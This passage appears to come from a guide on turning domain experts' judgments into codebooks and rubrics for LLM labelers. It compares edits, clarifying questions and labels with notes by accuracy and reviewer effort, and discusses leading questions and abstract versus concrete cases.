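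Editing lets the experts correct such mistakes, but it barely helped in the tutoring study. A reader can easily approve a plausible definition without noticing that it misclassifies a common case. The comparison with questions and notes is also less direct, because the experts edited a different set of 12 labels, which included the four that the models disputed most.

In the question variants, accuracy depended on how the model used the experts' answers. It was 1.8 points higher when the model also had its own descriptions of the ambiguities, perhaps because they helped it interpret short answers. It rose another 2.5 points when the model could revise every label that an answer dealt with. For example, an expert who explains why something is not a hint may also explain what it is.

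### Why notes may have done better

Labels with notes beat the best question variant by 4.4 points. The number of entries revised doesn't explain this gap, because the notes changed 24 entries and the best question variant changed 25. The number of revisions may explain part of the larger gap between the notes and the other question variants, which could change only 12 entries.

The order of the tasks is a more serious concern. Both experts edited first, answered questions next and labeled with notes last, with one to two weeks between tasks. By the time they wrote their notes, each had answered 36 demanding questions about the same codebook. The researchers swapped the experts' target labels between the last two tasks, but the questions also covered other labels. One expert said the quality of their own responses had changed over time. If the experts had done the last two tasks in opposite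 orders, the results would have given some indication of how much the order mattered.

The experts also answered the questions without seeing the disputed utterances, so they had to imagine what each question referred to, and the model had to infer how their answers applied to real tutoring. When they wrote notes, they saw the utterance and the conversation around it. Those conditions were closer to the final test, in which models labeled utterances in context.

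He, Zhou and colleagues divided the 30 labels into three groups by how much the models disagreed on them. The questions were mainly designed to clarify the difficult labels, and they worked nearly as well as notes there. On the group with the most disagreement, the F1 score was 0.30 with the initial codebook, 0.53 with the best question variant and 0.57 with notes. On the group with the least disagreement, the scores were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.73. This last group contains more than half of the test utterances, so it accounts for about three-fifths of the notes' overall lead in F1.

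It is also unclear how much the notes contributed, because the researchers did not test a codebook revised from the same 120 labels without them. The labels alone would have shown the model which side of each boundary the experts chose, and in the Databricks test, labels alone did about as well as notes once there were more than a few examples. Repeating the revision without the notes would take no more of the experts' time.

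The result against the experts' own codebook needs similar care. The experts had finished that codebook before the experiment began, so their few hours of answers and notes drew on six months of practice. The study therefore doesn't show that a team could skip those six months and get the same notes from experts new to the data. The experts had also written the codebook through discussions between people, and the study tested only how well models could apply it. Some of the test labels came from early in the project and stayed fixed while the experts' criteria developed, which could put the later codebook at a disadvantage. The study covered only two experts and one project, and its result may not hold for a task with two labels instead of 30.

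### What the work cost the reviewers

The experts' time and ratings give a fuller comparison than accuracy alone. Both ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Edits | Questions | Labels with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per expert | 6 entries | 36 answers | 60 utterances |
| Minutes per expert | 53 | 179 | 169 |
| Minutes per entry, answer or utterance | 8.9 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Words written or changed | 758 | 2,133 | 1,658 |
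| Mental effort | 5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Noticed new distinctions | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |

At these rates, a reviewer can answer 12 questions or give 21 labels with notes in an hour. These rates are averages, and the two people differed widely. One spent 26 minutes on the edits and 223 on the questions, while the other spent 81 and 136. For comparison, each expert estimated spending about 300 hours on the whole project, which included labeling thousands of utterances and writing the codebook.

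Labeling with notes took less time and effort than answering questions, and it led to better accuracy. The case for questions rests on the last row, where both experts gave them the highest possible rating for revealing distinctions they had not considered, even after six months with the codebook. A team that is still deciding what its labels should mean may value that more than a few points of accuracy.

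A team can limit the time reviewers spend by deciding in advance how long each item should take. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* describes a 2026 procedure in which experts compare three answers side by side, choose the best for content, presentation and overall quality, and write open comments. The designers kept this to a few questions that experts could answer in under five minutes per query, and left combining the comments to a later stage. For the shop, that means asking the reviewer only for what she alone can supply and having someone else draft the rubric.

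### Leading questions

A question can suggest its own answer. "Should we fail replies that coldly skip the apology?" implies that someone considers the missing apology a serious fault. If the reviewer has never thought about this, she may agree, and the team will record a rule she had not been using.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether questioning by GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after only writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, so the interviews did not noticeably push people in one direction. This is reassuring about five-minute conversations, but changes in individual people could have cancelled out across the group. The comparison also provides little evidence about a reviewer who answers dozens of questions about the same few labels.

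The tutoring experts' enthusiasm for the questions points to the same difficulty. If a reviewer first notices a distinction while answering a question, it cannot have been part of the rule behind her old labels, though it may still improve the rubric.

Evaluation tools can influence people's judgments even without asking questions. *Agile Deliberation* shows the model's verdict and reasoning beside the person's label, and asks for an explanation when they differ. Participants labeled the test images only after the session, so the tool's score would also have risen if it had led someone to adopt a new definition. For the notes task, He, Zhou and colleagues hid the models' votes and the label for which they had selected each utterance. They also shuffled the utterances so that a run of ten selected for the same label would not hint at that label.

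The shop can take similar precautions with its questions by asking "What would you do with an accurate reply that has no apology?" and allowing "I don't know" as an answer. It can also ask on one day whether a missing apology is serious enough to fail a reply, and on another whether accuracy is enough to pass one. A reviewer who says yes to both either has no settled view or has understood the questions differently.

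Clarifying questions can also come from the people who will apply the rule. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, had ten professional annotators label about 50 trial items for each of seven datasets. The team collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines before the main labeling began. Agreement in the finished datasets still varied widely, with kappa values from 0.39 for judging medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting bills. The paper has no figures from before the revision, so the benefit of the questions is unknown, but they at least concerned problems the annotators had run into.

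### Abstract questions and concrete cases

One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", and later accepted an address ending in ".edu". The written rule probably described the addresses the participant had in mind at the time. A reviewer who says that refund replies must apologize may likewise be thinking of angry customers, and may pass a two-line answer to a routine question even though it doesn't apologize.

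*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that used both approaches. Experts first discussed draft criteria for a chatbot and suggested changes. They then looked at real chatbot answers beside a judge model's scores and disagreed with some of the scores. From these examples, they saw how the judge was applying the criteria, which they could not have learned from the wording alone.

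One advantage of abstract questions is that a single answer can settle many cases. The stored "fail" on the refund reply left 128 of the 256 possible rules. Suppose the team asks the reviewer, "Do you pass every accurate reply?" A "yes" settles all four kinds of accurate reply and leaves only 8 rules. A "no" leaves 120, because she could fail any one or more of those four kinds. Asking for her verdict on one new kind of reply instead would leave 64, whichever way she decides.

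An abstract question therefore works well when the team expects a simple rule and the reviewer can state it confidently. A concrete case is safer when the criterion is a matter of degree, such as coldness, or when she judges by intuition. Concrete cases also work better after a "no", because the team can show her accurate replies with different faults until it finds the ones she rejects.

The case should differ from a familiar reply in only one way. If the team removes the invented deadline from the stored reply and also shortens it, the team can't tell from a "pass" whether length matters. The case must also be believable, because a reviewer who thinks no chatbot would write such a reply may judge it carelessly.

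Even if the reviewer answers "yes" to the abstract question, the team should show her the most likely exception, an accurate reply that is both cold and long, before adding "accurate replies always pass" to the rubric.
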